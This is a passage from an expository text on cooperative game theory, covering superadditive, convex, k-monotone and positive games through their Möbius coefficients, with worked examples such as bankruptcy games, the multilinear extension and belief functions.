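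To count the inequalities, place each player in S, in T or in neither, which can happen in 3ⁿ ways. In 2ⁿ of these S is empty, in 2ⁿ T is empty, and in one case both are. Since swapping S and T changes nothing, the number of inequalities is

(3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1)/2.

This gives 6 for three players, 25 for four and 28,501 for ten.

None of the superadditivity inequalities follows from the others. For given disjoint S and T, take the game u_S + u_T and lower the worth of S∪T from 2 to 3/2, leaving all other worths unchanged. Merging S and T now loses 1/2, which violates their inequality, but all the other inequalities still hold. Any other two disjoint coalitions that make up S∪T have a combined worth of at most 1, so they still gain by merging. The remaining inequalities either do not involve S∪T or have it on the smaller side, where lowering its worth makes them easier to satisfy.

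### Which coefficients must be non-negative

If S = {i} and T = {j}, the only crossing coalition is {i, j}, so superadditivity requires m(ij) ≥ 0 for every pair.

Superadditivity does not restrict the signs of the coefficients of coalitions with three or more players. Given any values for these coefficients, let M be the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones, and let every pair have coefficient M. Each crossing sum contains at least one pair, which contributes M, and the negative coefficients subtract at most M, so the game is superadditive.

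The pairs do limit how negative the larger coefficients can be. For three players, the crossing sum of {1} and {2, 3} gives

m(12) + m(13) + m(123) ≥ 0,

and there are two more inequalities like it. Together they say that m(123) can be negative only up to the sum of the two smallest pair coefficients. If these are 0.4 and 0, as in the water example, the coefficient of the whole group could fall from 0.8 to −0.4 before some merger became harmful.

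Raising a coefficient preserves superadditivity, because crossing sums only add coefficients. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) uses this fact in a proof. One can raise the coefficients of a superadditive game one coalition at a time until all coalitions of the same size, from pairs upwards, have the same non-negative coefficient, and every game along the way is superadditive.

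### The three-player family and the majority game

For the family with v(i) = 0, v(ij) = a and v(N) = 1, the six inequalities reduce to two. The pairs give a ≥ 0. A single firm joining the other two gives

a + a + (1 − 3a) = 1 − a ≥ 0.

The game is therefore superadditive exactly when 0 ≤ a ≤ 1. The coefficient of N is 1 − 3a, which is negative for 1/3 < a ≤ 1.

At a = 1, the majority game, the crossing sum of a single player and a pair is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the third player adds nothing and superadditivity holds with equality. With pair coefficients of 1, −2 is the lowest coefficient the triple can have in a superadditive game. Lee and colleagues obtain the same game from budgets. If one indivisible item is too expensive for any single player but two can afford it together, the second member of a coalition adds the item's full value and the third adds nothing.

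Outside the range, the cover of each game is a multiple of the game at one end of the range. If a is negative, no pair would work together, and the cover is the unanimity game on N, which is the family's a = 0 case. At a = −1, for example, v is not superadditive, but it has the same core as the unanimity game, consisting of all divisions of 1 in which nobody receives a negative amount. If a is greater than 1, three firms do best when two work and the third stays idle, so the cover is a times the majority game.

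Superadditivity makes the grand coalition the most productive arrangement, but that is not enough reason to expect it to form. Aumann and Dreze give an example from Michael Maschler in which single players are worth 0, pairs 8 and all three together 9. Dividing these worths by 9 gives the family's game with a = 8/9. Suppose players 1 and 2 meet without player 3. They can form a pair and get 4 each. If they invite player 3, an equal division would leave them with only 3 each. They would both do better than 4 if they gave player 3 just 1/2, but once player 3 joins them, the outcome of the bargaining is uncertain. So the pair may well form, and the three players would then get a total of 8 instead of 9.

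### Superadditive and monotone games

If a superadditive game gives no single player a negative worth, it is monotone, because

v(S∪{i}) ≥ v(S) + v(i) ≥ v(S)

whenever player i is not in S, and one can add players one at a time. As Dehez points out, the zero-normalization of a superadditive game is therefore always monotone. The condition on single players matters, as the game of negative water costs showed: it is superadditive, but its worths fall as coalitions grow.

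The converse is false, since a game can be monotone without being superadditive. For example, take a four-player game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it has at least two players and 0 otherwise. Adding a player never lowers a coalition's worth, but two disjoint pairs are worth 2 in total and only 1 when merged.

Since pairs can be given any coefficient that is large enough, superadditivity alone puts no limit on the size of the others. Fixing the total worth does. Grabisch and Miranda (2015), in *Exact bounds of the Möbius inverse of monotone set functions*, proved the theorem that gave the limits of 462 and −462 for twelve players. For a coalition T with t ≥ 2 members in any monotone game with v(N) = 1, it states that

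−C(t − 1, l′) ≤ m(T) ≤ C(t − 1, l), where l = 2⌊t/4⌋ and l′ = 2⌊(t − 1)/4⌋ + 1.

Here ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number. A single player's coefficient lies between 0 and 1.

Threshold games, the committee games described earlier, reach these limits. The table gives the limits on m(N) and the quotas (the number of votes needed) at which these games reach them.

| Players | Largest m(N) | Quota | Smallest m(N) | Quota |
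|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 or 3 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | −4 | 2 or 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | −10 | 3 |
| 7 | 15 | 3 or 5 | −20 | 4 |
| 8 | 35 | 4 | −35 | 5 |

The proof averages v over all n! ways of renaming the players. This does not change m(N), because the coefficient of v(S) in the inversion formula for m(N) depends only on the size of S. The averaged game is symmetric, is still monotone and still gives N a worth of 1. Let f(s) be its worth for a coalition of size s. The steps f(q) − f(q − 1) are non-negative and add up to 1, and the averaged game is a weighted average of the threshold games, with these steps as weights. So m(N) is the same weighted average of the threshold games' coefficients, (−1)^(n−q) C(n − 1, q − 1), and must lie between the smallest and the largest of them.

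For a smaller coalition T, the same argument applies to the subgame on T, whose total worth is at most 1. The limits are attained by a threshold game in which only members of T count toward the threshold. Its coefficients are zero for every coalition with a member outside T, so restricting to k-additive games does not tighten the limits for coalitions of up to k players.

By Stirling's approximation, both limits grow in size like 2ⁿ⁻¹/√(πn/2). For twelve players this gives about 472, against an exact value of 462. The formula in Grabisch and Miranda's paper is twice as large and would give 943. The growth matters in practice because it affects how wide a range a program must search when fitting a game's coefficients to data.

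Superadditivity narrows the range only a little. A threshold game is superadditive exactly when its quota is more than half the number of players, so that two disjoint coalitions cannot both be worth 1. With an odd number of players, a superadditive threshold game attains each limit. With an even number, one of the two limits requires a quota of exactly half, and superadditive games cannot reach it. For four players this is the upper limit of 3. Averaging over renamings keeps a game superadditive, so it is again enough to look at symmetric games, for which

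m(N) = 1 − 4f(3) + 6f(2) − 4f(1).

Superadditivity requires f(3) ≥ f(2) + f(1) and 2f(2) ≤ 1, which gives m(N) ≤ 1 + 2f(2) − 8f(1) ≤ 2. The game with worth 0 for single players, 1/2 for pairs and triples, and 1 for all four players is superadditive and has m(N) = 2. Requiring superadditivity therefore lowers the maximum of m(N) from 3 to 2.

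## Convex games

Superadditivity compares groups that have no members in common, so it does not prevent a player from adding less to a large group than to a small one. In the majority game the second player to arrive adds 1 and the third adds nothing, yet no merger does any harm. Convexity excludes such cases. A game v is convex if

v(S∪T) + v(S∩T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for all coalitions S and T.

If one of the two coalitions contains the other, both sides are equal. If S and T are disjoint, the inequality reduces to superadditivity. The new cases are those in which S and T overlap. Let R be the overlap, A the players who are only in S, and B the players who are only in T. Subtracting 2v(R) from both sides gives

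v(R∪A∪B) − v(R) ≥ [v(R∪A) − v(R)] + [v(R∪B) − v(R)].

In a convex game, coalitions A and B together add at least as much to any existing coalition R as the sum of what each would add without the other. Superadditivity requires this only when R is empty. In the water example, players A and C each add 0.4 million to player B's savings if only one of them joins, but 1.6 million in total if both do.

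Maschler, Peleg and Shapley (1967), in *The Kernel and Bargaining Set for Convex Games*, point out that a convex game need not be monotone. The game of negative water costs is again an example.

Mathematicians outside game theory call the same property supermodularity, and call a function submodular if the inequality is reversed. Deza and Hall (2025), in *Sum of Squares Submodularity*, describe submodular functions as encoding diminishing returns. Much of the literature is about submodular functions, and its results apply to convex games after a change of sign.

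### Three equivalent forms

The definition is equivalent to a condition on single players and to a condition on pairs of players.

- **Growing contributions:** v(T∪{i}) − v(T) ≥ v(S∪{i}) − v(S) whenever S ⊆ T and player i is not in T.
- **Non-negative pairwise differences:** Δ_ij v(R) = v(R∪{i, j}) − v(R∪{i}) − v(R∪{j}) + v(R) ≥ 0 for any two players i and j and any coalition R that contains neither.

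Growing contributions follow from the definition when we apply it to the coalitions S∪{i} and T. Their union is T∪{i} and their intersection is S, so v(T∪{i}) + v(S) ≥ v(S∪{i}) + v(T). The pairwise differences follow from growing contributions when we compare what i adds to R with what i adds to R∪{j}.

It remains to get back from the pairwise differences to the definition. Take any S and T with overlap R. List the players who are only in S as i₁, …, i_p and those who are only in T as j₁, …, j_q, in any order. Let g(k, l) be the worth of R together with the first k players of the one list and the first l players of the other. Now consider the sum of

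g(k, l) − g(k−1, l) − g(k, l−1) + g(k−1, l−1)

over all k from 1 to p and all l from 1 to q. Each term is the pairwise difference for i_k and j_l in the presence of the players who come before them. One can picture the values of g at the points of a grid, with one term for each small square. Neighbouring squares share corners with opposite signs, so everything cancels except the four corners of the whole grid:

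g(p, q) − g(0, q) − g(p, 0) + g(0, 0) = v(S∪T) − v(T) − v(S) + v(S∩T).

The right-hand side is therefore a sum of pq pairwise differences. If none of them is negative, the game is convex. If S and T are disjoint, then g(0, 0) = v(∅) = 0 and the same sum proves superadditivity.

In the game v(S) = |S|², all pairwise differences equal 2, so v(S∪T) + v(S∩T) exceeds v(S) + v(T) by 2|S∖T||T∖S|. *A generalization of the Shapley-Ichiishi result* (Kuipers, Vermeulen and Voorneveld, 2010) uses this game as an example of strict convexity, which means that the two sums are equal only when one coalition contains the other.

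Kuipers and colleagues credit Tatsuro Ichiishi with the form in terms of growing contributions. Tanino (2011), in *On Convexity of Cooperative Games*, also gives a version for groups: a group adds at least as much to T as to any S inside T. This version follows by letting the group's members join one at a time. Studený and Kroupa (2014), in *Core-based criterion for extreme supermodular functions*, list fifteen equivalent conditions, several of them about the core.

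### Worths that depend on a total

Many convex games have the form v(S) = f(w(S)), where each player i has a non-negative weight wᵢ, w(S) is the total weight of S, and f is an ordinary convex function with f(0) = 0. Adding wᵢ to a larger total raises f by at least as much as adding it to a smaller one, so a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition grows, and the game is convex.

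Bankruptcy games, which Kuipers and colleagues trace to Barry O'Neill and to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, have this form. Suppose three creditors claim 100, 200 and 300 from an estate of 400. A coalition's worth is what remains after the other creditors have received their full claims, or zero if nothing remains. The claims add up to 600, so this is

v(S) = max(0, w(S) − 200), where w(S) is the total claim of S.

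Creditor 3 adds 100 when alone, 200 when joining creditor 1, and 300 when joining creditor 2 or both of the others.

If all weights are 1, the game is symmetric and v(S) = f(|S|). Such a game is convex exactly when the n − 1 second differences f(s+2) − 2f(s+1) + f(s), for s = 0, …, n − 2, are all non-negative.

### The inequalities for the coefficients

The difference identity turns the condition on pairs into a condition on coefficients. A game is convex exactly when

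Σ m({i, j}∪K) ≥ 0, with the sum over all K ⊆ R,

for any two players i and j and every set R of other players. In terms of projects, the sum is the total value of those that need both i and j and otherwise only people from R. For R = ∅, {k} and {k, l} the inequalities are

m(ij) ≥ 0,

m(ij) + m(ijk) ≥ 0,

m(ij) + m(ijk) + m(ijl) + m(ijkl) ≥ 0.

In the bankruptcy game, the pairs have coefficients m(12) = 100, m(13) = 100 and m(23) = 200, and the coalition of all three creditors has coefficient −100. Adding −100 to each pair's coefficient gives 0, 0 and 100, so every inequality holds. Even ordinary convex games can therefore have negative coefficients.

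A 2-additive game is convex exactly when m(ij) ≥ 0 for every pair. Superadditivity is equivalent to the same condition, so the two properties coincide for these games. Deza and Hall give an example with negative pair coefficients, in which c(S) is the number of links between S and the rest of a network. Each link between i and j contributes xᵢ + xⱼ − 2xᵢxⱼ to the polynomial of c. If each link between S and the rest of the network costs 1, the game with worths −c(S) has coefficient 2 for each linked pair and is convex, because a link no longer costs anything once both its ends are in S.

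### Convexity beside superadditivity

The coefficients also give the union-intersection inequality directly. In v(S∪T) + v(S∩T) − v(S) − v(T), the coefficient of a coalition inside both S and T cancels, as does that of a coalition inside only one of them. This leaves

Σ m(L) ≥ 0, with the sum over all L ⊆ S∪T that lie inside neither S nor T.

Studený and Kroupa include this form in their list. With A, B and the overlap R as before, it sums the coefficients of all L ⊆ A∪B∪R that meet both A and B. When R is empty, this is the crossing sum from superadditivity. Convexity therefore requires the crossing sums to stay non-negative when they also include the projects that need some people from R.

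With three players, each property amounts to six inequalities:

| | Superadditive | Convex |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | m(12) ≥ 0 | m(12) ≥ 0 |
| | m(13) ≥ 0 | m(13) ≥ 0 |
| | m(23) ≥ 0 | m(23) ≥ 0 |
| With all three players | m(12) + m(13) + m(123) ≥ 0 | m(12) + m(123) ≥ 0 |
| | m(12) + m(23) + m(123) ≥ 0 | m(13) + m(123) ≥ 0 |
| | m(13) + m(23) + m(123) ≥ 0 | m(23) + m(123) ≥ 0 |

In a superadditive game, the coefficients of any two pairs must together be large enough to offset a negative m(123). In a convex game, each pair's coefficient must be large enough by itself, so m(123) cannot be lower than minus the smallest pair coefficient. In the water example, A and C save nothing as a pair, so convexity requires the coefficient of the whole group to be at least 0, whereas superadditivity allows it to fall to −0.4. The total saving must therefore be at least 0.8 million for convexity, but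 only 0.4 million for superadditivity.

For the three-player family the convexity inequalities are m(ij) = a ≥ 0 and

m(ij) + m(N) = a + (1 − 3a) = 1 − 2a ≥ 0.

The game is convex exactly when 0 ≤ a ≤ 1/2, which is half the range in which it is superadditive. The first, second and third firms to join add 0, a and 1 − a, and these contributions never decrease when 0 ≤ a ≤ 1/2. At a = 3/4 they are 0, 3/4 and 1/4. Every merger still increases the total value, but the third firm adds less than the second. For a between 1/3 and 1/2, the game is convex even though the coefficient of N is negative.

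Convexity also has a consequence for mergers that bring no gain. Suppose two disjoint groups A and B make up all of N and v(N) = v(A) + v(B). The grid argument writes the gain from merging, here zero, as a sum of pairwise differences with one player from A and one from B. In a convex game none of them is negative, so all of them are zero. By changing the order in which the players arrive, one can make any such difference Δ_ij v(R) appear in the sum. Hence all these differences vanish, and so do the coefficients of all coalitions with members in both groups. The game then splits into two unrelated games, one on A and one on B, and

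v(S) = v(S∩A) + v(S∩B) for every coalition S.

Maschler and colleagues prove this for any number of groups, using the worths of coalitions. It does not hold for superadditive games in general. In the three-player majority game, the third player adds nothing by joining the other two together, but adds 1 by joining either of them alone.

### None of the inequalities is redundant

There are n(n − 1)/2 ways to choose i and j, and 2^(n−2) ways to choose R from the other players. Convexity therefore takes

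n(n − 1)/2 · 2^(n−2)

inequalities. The table compares this with the number for superadditivity and with the number of union-intersection inequalities, leaving out the trivial ones in which one coalition contains the other.

| Players | Superadditivity | Convexity, pairwise differences | Convexity, unions and intersections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 25 | 24 | 55 |
| 5 | 90 | 80 | 285 |
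| 10 | 28,501 | 11,520 | 465,751 |

Convexity is stronger than superadditivity, but with four or more players it requires fewer inequalities. This is because every other convexity inequality follows from summing pairwise differences, while the superadditivity inequalities have no similar reduction.

Kuipers and colleagues proved that none of the pairwise-difference inequalities is redundant. For each choice of i, j and R, they construct a game that violates only the corresponding inequality. In this game, the coalition R∪{i, j} has coefficient −1. The coalitions R∪{i} and R∪{j}, and every coalition with a member outside R∪{i, j}, have coefficient 1, and all others have coefficient 0.

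The sum for i, j and R is then −1. Any other sum that contains the coefficient −1 also contains a coefficient of 1. Since no other coefficient is negative, such a sum is not negative. If it is for the same pair i, j but a larger set than R, it contains the coefficient of {i, j, k} for some k outside R, which is 1. If it is for a different pair, that pair lacks i or j. The coefficients of R∪{j} and R∪{i} are both 1, and the sum contains the first if the pair lacks i and the second if the pair lacks j.

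With three players and R = {3}, the construction gives m(13) = m(23) = 1 and m(123) = −1, with all other coefficients 0. Player 3 can be seen as the seller of a single item that players 1 and 2, the buyers, each value at 1. The seller and one buyer can gain 1 by trading, and a second buyer adds nothing. The game is superadditive but not convex. Only the inequality m(12) + m(123) ≥ 0 fails, because the buyers are substitutes for each other once the seller is present.

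Since the convex games form a cone of full dimension, the pairwise-difference inequalities are the unique shortest list of linear inequalities that describes them, up to multiplying each inequality by a positive number. Each inequality describes a facet of the cone, one of its flat sides of highest dimension.

Grabisch and Kroupa (2018), in *The cone of supermodular games on finite distributive lattices*, extend the result to games in which some players can join only after others. They keep the inequalities for which R, R∪{i} and R∪{j} are all permitted coalitions. In a four-player example where player 1 can join only after players 2 and 3, nine non-empty coalitions are possible and 7 inequalities replace the usual 24. To prove that an inequality is not redundant, they use a game that should break only that inequality, but in some four-player cases it breaks a second one. The game of Kuipers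 and colleagues still works in this setting, because leaving out coalitions only removes inequalities.

### Alternating coefficients

Like superadditivity, convexity requires the coefficients of pairs to be non-negative. It does not restrict the signs of the other coefficients, because each inequality includes the coefficient of a pair, which can be large enough to outweigh any negative terms.

Large pair coefficients are not even necessary. Suppose each of n players needs a machine that costs 1, and any group can share a single machine. A non-empty group S then saves

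v(S) = |S| − 1.

The first player to arrive adds 0 and every later player adds 1, so a player's contribution never falls as the coalition grows, and the game is convex. For three players, the game is twice the member of the family with a = 1/2.

To find its coefficients, write v as the additive game |S| minus the game that is worth 1 for every non-empty coalition. The additive game affects only the coefficients of single players. For the other game, the inversion formula adds up (−1)^(|T|−|S|) over the non-empty S ⊆ T. Including the empty set would make this sum zero, so without it the sum is −(−1)^|T|. Subtracting gives

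m(T) = (−1)^|T| for every coalition T of two or more players,

and m(i) = 0 for single players.

With four players, the six pairs have coefficient 1, the four triples −1 and the whole group 1. The total is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, which is v(N), and a group of three gets 3 − 1 = 2. The convexity inequalities for a given pair are

1 ≥ 0 for R = ∅,

1 − 1 = 0 for each R with one player,

1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 for the R with both other players.

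Of the 24 inequalities, 6 are strict and 18 hold with equality. With ten players, 502 of the 1,013 coalitions of two or more have a negative coefficient, even though no player's marginal contribution falls as a coalition grows.

The game worth |S| − 1 on every non-empty coalition S is closely related to the unanimity game on N, which has only one non-zero coefficient. Replacing each coalition by its complement exchanges unions and intersections, so if v is convex, the function v(N∖S) satisfies the same inequality. Subtracting v(N) makes the empty coalition worth 0, and one can then zero-normalize the result. For the unanimity game on N, v(N∖S) − v(N) is −1 for every non-empty S, and zero-normalizing gives |S| − 1. The same operation turns |S| − 1 back into the unanimity game. Studený and Kroupa describe this duality for all zero-normalized convex games. It preserves convexity but can turn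 a single positive coefficient into hundreds of coefficients of both signs.

Convexity does limit the size of the coefficients when the total worth is fixed. Let v be a convex game with v(N) = 1 in which no single player has a negative worth. As with monotone games, averaging over all renamings of the players leaves m(N) unchanged, so it is enough to look at symmetric games. A symmetric convex game of this kind is a weighted average of the additive game |S|/n and the games

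max(0, |S| − k)/(n − k), for k = 1, …, n − 1,

in which the first k players to arrive add nothing and the others all add the same amount. The only non-zero second difference of such a game is at s = k − 1, which gives

m(N) = (−1)^(n−k−1) C(n − 1, k − 1)/(n − 1).

Apart from the sign, these are the coefficients of the threshold games divided by n − 1. For four players, m(N) lies between −1 and 1, compared with −3 and 3 for monotone games. For twelve players, the limits are −42 and 42 instead of −462 and 462. The limits still roughly double with each additional player.

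### Convexity and fractional participation

The game's polynomial, which Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, calls the multilinear extension F, gives the expected worth when each player i joins with probability xᵢ. The possible lists of probabilities form a cube whose corners are the coalitions. A game is convex exactly when

∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ≥ 0 for all i ≠ j, everywhere on the cube.

This derivative depends only on the participation levels x_k of the players k other than i and j. At a corner where exactly the players in R take part, apart from i and j, it equals Δ_ij v(R). At any other point, it is the expected value of Δ_ij v(R) when each of these players k joins R independently with probability x_k. An average of non-negative numbers is non-negative, so if the derivative is non-negative at every corner, it is non-negative throughout the cube. Deza and Hall note the same equivalence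 between corners and cube for submodular functions. *Even and Odd Marginal Worth Vectors, Owen's Multilinear Extension and Convex Games* (Rafels and Ybern, 1995) also characterizes convex games through Owen's extension.

In the three-player family at a = 3/4, the derivative for firms 1 and 2 is 3/4 − (5/4)x₃. Firms 1 and 2 therefore raise each other's expected marginal contributions if firm 3 joins with a probability below 0.6, and lower them if the probability is higher.

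For the game |S| − 1, the expected worth is the expected number of participants minus the probability that at least one player takes part:

F(x) = x₁ + … + xₙ − 1 + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ).

Its second derivative for players 1 and 2 is the product of 1 − x_k over all other players k, which is never negative on the cube. With four players this is (1 − x₃)(1 − x₄) = 1 − x₃ − x₄ + x₃x₄. The expanded form has the alternating coefficients again, which make its sign harder to see than in the factored form.

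The extension of a convex game need not be a convex function in the usual sense. For the unanimity game on {1, 2}, F is x₁x₂. If both players participate at level t, the expected worth is t², which curves upwards, but if one participates at level t and the other at 1 − t, it is t(1 − t), which curves downwards. Since F is linear in each variable, its second derivative along a straight line with direction d is the sum of dᵢdⱼ ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ over i ≠ j. For a convex game, this sum is non-negative if no dᵢ is negative, so F curves upwards, or is straight, along any line on which no player's participation falls. Both the survey *Submodular Functions* (2009) and *Optimal universal sets for submodular functions* (2026) use this argument with the signs reversed.

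In particular, if all players join with the same probability p, the expected worth of a convex game is a convex function of p. For the three-player family, this function is 3ap² + (1 − 3a)p³. Its second derivative is linear in p, running from 6a at p = 0 to 6(1 − 2a) at p = 1, so the game is convex exactly when the function is. With four players, the function can be convex even when the game is not. For example, the symmetric game with worths 0, 1, 3/2 and 3 for one to four players is not convex, because its second differences are 1, −1/2 and 1, but the second derivative of its expected worth is 12(1 − 3p + 3p²), which is positive for every p.

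The union-intersection inequality also carries over to fractional participation. Given two points x and y of the cube, let x∨y take the larger and x∧y the smaller of the two participation levels for each player. For a convex game,

F(x∨y) + F(x∧y) ≥ F(x) + F(y).

Tanino states this for games whose coefficients are all non-negative, but non-negative mixed derivatives are enough. The proof is the grid argument with very small steps. Some players increase their participation between x∧y and x, others do so between x∧y and y, and no player is in both groups. The difference between the two sides of the inequality is therefore an integral of mixed derivatives, each taken with respect to one player from each group.

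Tanino's survey also covers the Lovász extension, which replaces the product of the xᵢ in each term with the smallest of them. A game is convex exactly when its Lovász extension is concave. For the unanimity game on {1, 2}, this extension is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, which is concave, whereas the product x₁x₂ is neither convex nor concave.

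## Games with non-negative coefficients

Convexity requires certain sums of coefficients to be non-negative. The simplest way to meet all these requirements is for every term in these sums to be non-negative.

A game is positive if m(T) ≥ 0 for every coalition T, and almost positive if m(T) ≥ 0 for every coalition of two or more players. The convexity inequalities involve only the coefficients of coalitions of two or more players, so every almost positive game is convex. The converse is false, as the three-player family will show.

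A game is almost positive exactly when its zero-normalization is positive, so positive and almost positive games differ only in the private incomes they allow. Positive games are monotone, because enlarging a coalition can only add non-negative terms to its value. An almost positive game need not be monotone, as the game of negative water costs shows. It is almost positive because its coefficients for coalitions of two or more players are the same as in the savings game.

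*Axiomatization of the core of positive games* (Dehez, 2024) traces the class of positive games to a 1975 paper by Vasil'ev. *A characterization of a cone of pseudo-Boolean functions via supermodularity-type inequalities* (Crama, Hammer and Holzman, 1989) studies almost positive games as polynomials in which only the linear terms may have negative coefficients.

### How much stronger than convexity

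In the three-player family, m(ij) = a and m(N) = 1 − 3a, so the game is positive exactly when 0 ≤ a ≤ 1/3. It is convex up to a = 1/2. At a = 0.4, for example, the game is convex but not positive, because m(N) = −0.2.

The comparison extends to three players who are not interchangeable. Take a zero-normalized game with v(N) = 1 and call the worths of the pairs x, y and z. The game is

- superadditive if x, y and z all lie between 0 and 1,
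- convex if, in addition, no two of them add up to more than 1,
- positive if, in addition, all three together add up to at most 1.

The superadditive three-player games fill a cube of volume 1, in which the convex games take up 1/4 and the positive games 1/6, so two thirds of the convex games are positive. The superadditive games with a non-empty core fill 5/6 of the cube. Dehez reports, from work with Pier Mario Pacini, that 30% of these games are convex and 20% are positive, which matches the volumes above. He describes the proportion for more than three players as an open question.

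### Monotonicity of higher order

Between convexity and positivity lies a series of conditions, one for each whole number k ≥ 2. A game is k-monotone if every choice of k coalitions S₁, …, Sₖ satisfies

v(S₁∪…∪Sₖ) ≥ Σ (−1)^(|I|+1) v(⋂ Sᵢ), with the sum over all non-empty I ⊆ {1, …, k} and the intersection over i in I.

The right-hand side is the inclusion-exclusion formula for the size of a union, with worths in place of sizes. For an additive game the two sides are equal. For k = 2 the condition is convexity, and for k = 3 it reads

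v(S₁∪S₂∪S₃) ≥ v(S₁) + v(S₂) + v(S₃) − v(S₁∩S₂) − v(S₁∩S₃) − v(S₂∩S₃) + v(S₁∩S₂∩S₃).

If the last two of the k coalitions are the same, the terms that include the last coalition but not the one before it cancel against the terms that include both, and the inequality for the first k − 1 coalitions remains. Every k-monotone game is therefore (k − 1)-monotone.

The game with a = 0.4 is 2-monotone but not 3-monotone. Take the coalitions {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Their union is worth 1 and each of them is worth 0.4. Any two have a single player in common, who is worth 0, and no player belongs to all three. The inequality would need

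1 ≥ 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2.

It fails by 0.2, which is the size of the negative coefficient m(N) = −0.2.

This is a case of an identity due to Chateauneuf and Jaffray (1989), in *Some characterizations of lower probabilities and other monotone capacities*. The left-hand side of the inequality minus the right-hand side equals

Σ m(L), with the sum over all L ⊆ S₁∪…∪Sₖ that lie inside none of the Sᵢ.

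To see why, count how often m(L) appears for some L inside the union. The term v(S₁∪…∪Sₖ) contains it once. If L lies inside d of the k coalitions, the inclusion-exclusion sum contains it

C(d, 1) − C(d, 2) + C(d, 3) − … = 1 − (1 − 1)^d

times, which is 1 if d ≥ 1 and 0 if d = 0. Only the coalitions with d = 0 survive the subtraction. For two disjoint coalitions the sum is the crossing sum from superadditivity.

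### The criterion for the coefficients

Checking every choice of k coalitions would be laborious, but shorter sums are enough. A game is k-monotone exactly when

Σ m(L) ≥ 0, with the sum over all L such that A ⊆ L ⊆ B,

for every coalition A with 2 to k members and every B that contains A. By the difference identity this sum is Δ_A v(B∖A), so k-monotonicity means that all differences of orders 2 to k are non-negative. Chateauneuf and Jaffray proved this criterion too.

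For one direction, suppose the game is k-monotone and A = {i₁, …, i_p}, with p between 2 and k. We apply the inequality for p coalitions to B∖{i₁}, …, B∖{i_p}. Their union is B, and a coalition L ⊆ B lies inside none of them exactly when it contains A, so the sum in the identity runs over all L with A ⊆ L ⊆ B.

For the other direction, take any S₁, …, Sₖ with union U. The identity leaves the coalitions L ⊆ U that are not contained in any Sⱼ. Fix an order of the players and, for each such L, mark its earliest member outside S₁. Then find the next Sⱼ that contains every player marked so far, and mark the earliest member of L outside it. Continue until no Sⱼ contains all the marked players. Each step uses a different Sⱼ, so L ends up with at most k marked players. It has at least two, because any single player in U belongs to some Sⱼ.

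We group together coalitions for which the procedure marks the same players in the same order. Every coalition in a group contains the set A of marked players, contains none of the players whom the procedure would have marked instead, and may contain any of the other players in U. Each group therefore consists of all L with A ⊆ L ⊆ B for some B, and its coefficients add up to a difference of order between 2 and k. If none of these differences is negative, neither is their sum, which proves the inequality.

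Setting A = B = L in the criterion leaves a single term. In a k-monotone game, therefore,

m(L) ≥ 0 for every coalition L with 2 to k members,

as Grabisch and Tiwary (2026), in *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games*, point out. Larger coalitions can still have negative coefficients. For example, take four players and let a coalition be worth 0 if it has at most two members, 1 if it has three, and 3 if it has all four. The coefficients are 1 for each triple and −1 for the whole group. The third differences are 1 and 0 and no second difference is negative, so the game is 3-monotone. It is not 4-monotone, because the four triples would require 3 ≥ 4.

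If an n-player game is n-monotone, it has no negative coefficient on any coalition of two or more players. Conversely, if no such coefficient is negative, all the sums in the criterion are non-negative for every k. A game is therefore monotone of every order exactly when it is almost positive, and an n-player game that is n-monotone is also monotone of every higher order. It also follows that a k-additive game is almost positive if it is k-monotone. For k = 2, this is the earlier result that a 2-additive game is convex exactly when its pairs have non-negative coefficients.

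Many of the inequalities in the criterion follow from others. A difference of order below k starts at m(A) when S is empty and changes by a difference of the next order each time a player joins S. The criterion therefore reduces to m(A) ≥ 0 for coalitions of 2 to k − 1 players and Δ_A v(S) ≥ 0 for |A| = k. With four players, this takes 24 inequalities for k = 2, 14 for k = 3 and 11 for k = 4. A stronger condition can need more inequalities. With ten players, the number rises from 11,520 for k = 2 to 15,405 for k = 3, but is only 1,013 for k = 10.

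In *Modularity and Monotonicity of Games*, Asano and Kojima (2013) show which coefficients must be zero when the inclusion-exclusion formula holds with equality for certain families of coalitions. In one case of their theorem, the formula holds for B∖{i}, B∖{j} and B∖{k}, for every coalition B and any three distinct members i, j and k of B. All third differences are then zero, so the coefficients of all coalitions of three or more players are also zero and the game is 2-additive.

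*Submodularity, supermodularity, and higher-order monotonicities of pseudo-Boolean functions* (2005) treats these differences as derivatives of the game's polynomial and defines classes of functions by the signs of those derivatives. It also characterizes each class by inequalities in the function's values.

### Degrees of belief

Statisticians and decision theorists arrived at the same mathematics while studying evidence. In their version, the players are possible states of the world, exactly one of which is true, and a coalition is an event. The value v(S) measures how strongly the evidence supports the claim that the true state lies in S.

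These functions are capacities, which go back to Gustave Choquet's work in the 1950s. *Dominance of capacities by k-additive belief functions* (Miranda, Grabisch and Gil, 2006) defines a capacity as a monotone set function that assigns 0 to the empty set and 1 to N. In 1967 Arthur Dempster proposed representing uncertainty by lower probabilities of this kind, and in 1976 Glenn Shafer developed the idea under the name of belief functions. A belief function is a capacity that is k-monotone for every k.

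Asano and Kojima credit Shafer with the theorem that a game has all these properties, except possibly v(N) = 1, exactly when its coefficients are non-negative. A belief function's coefficients also sum to v(N) = 1, so one can read them as probabilities. In Shafer's theory, m(T) is a mass, the probability that the evidence narrows the truth down to T and no further.

Suppose one of three suspects, 1, 2 and 3, committed a burglary. With probability 0.5 the evidence shows that it was 1 or 2, with probability 0.3 that it was 3, and with probability 0.2 it shows nothing. The masses are m(12) = 0.5, m(3) = 0.3 and m(123) = 0.2. The degree of belief that the burglar is 1 or 2 is 0.5, but the degree of belief in each of them alone is 0. An ordinary probability would have to divide the 0.5 between 1 and 2.

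In general, let X be a random set that equals T with probability m(T). Then

v(S) = probability that X ⊆ S.

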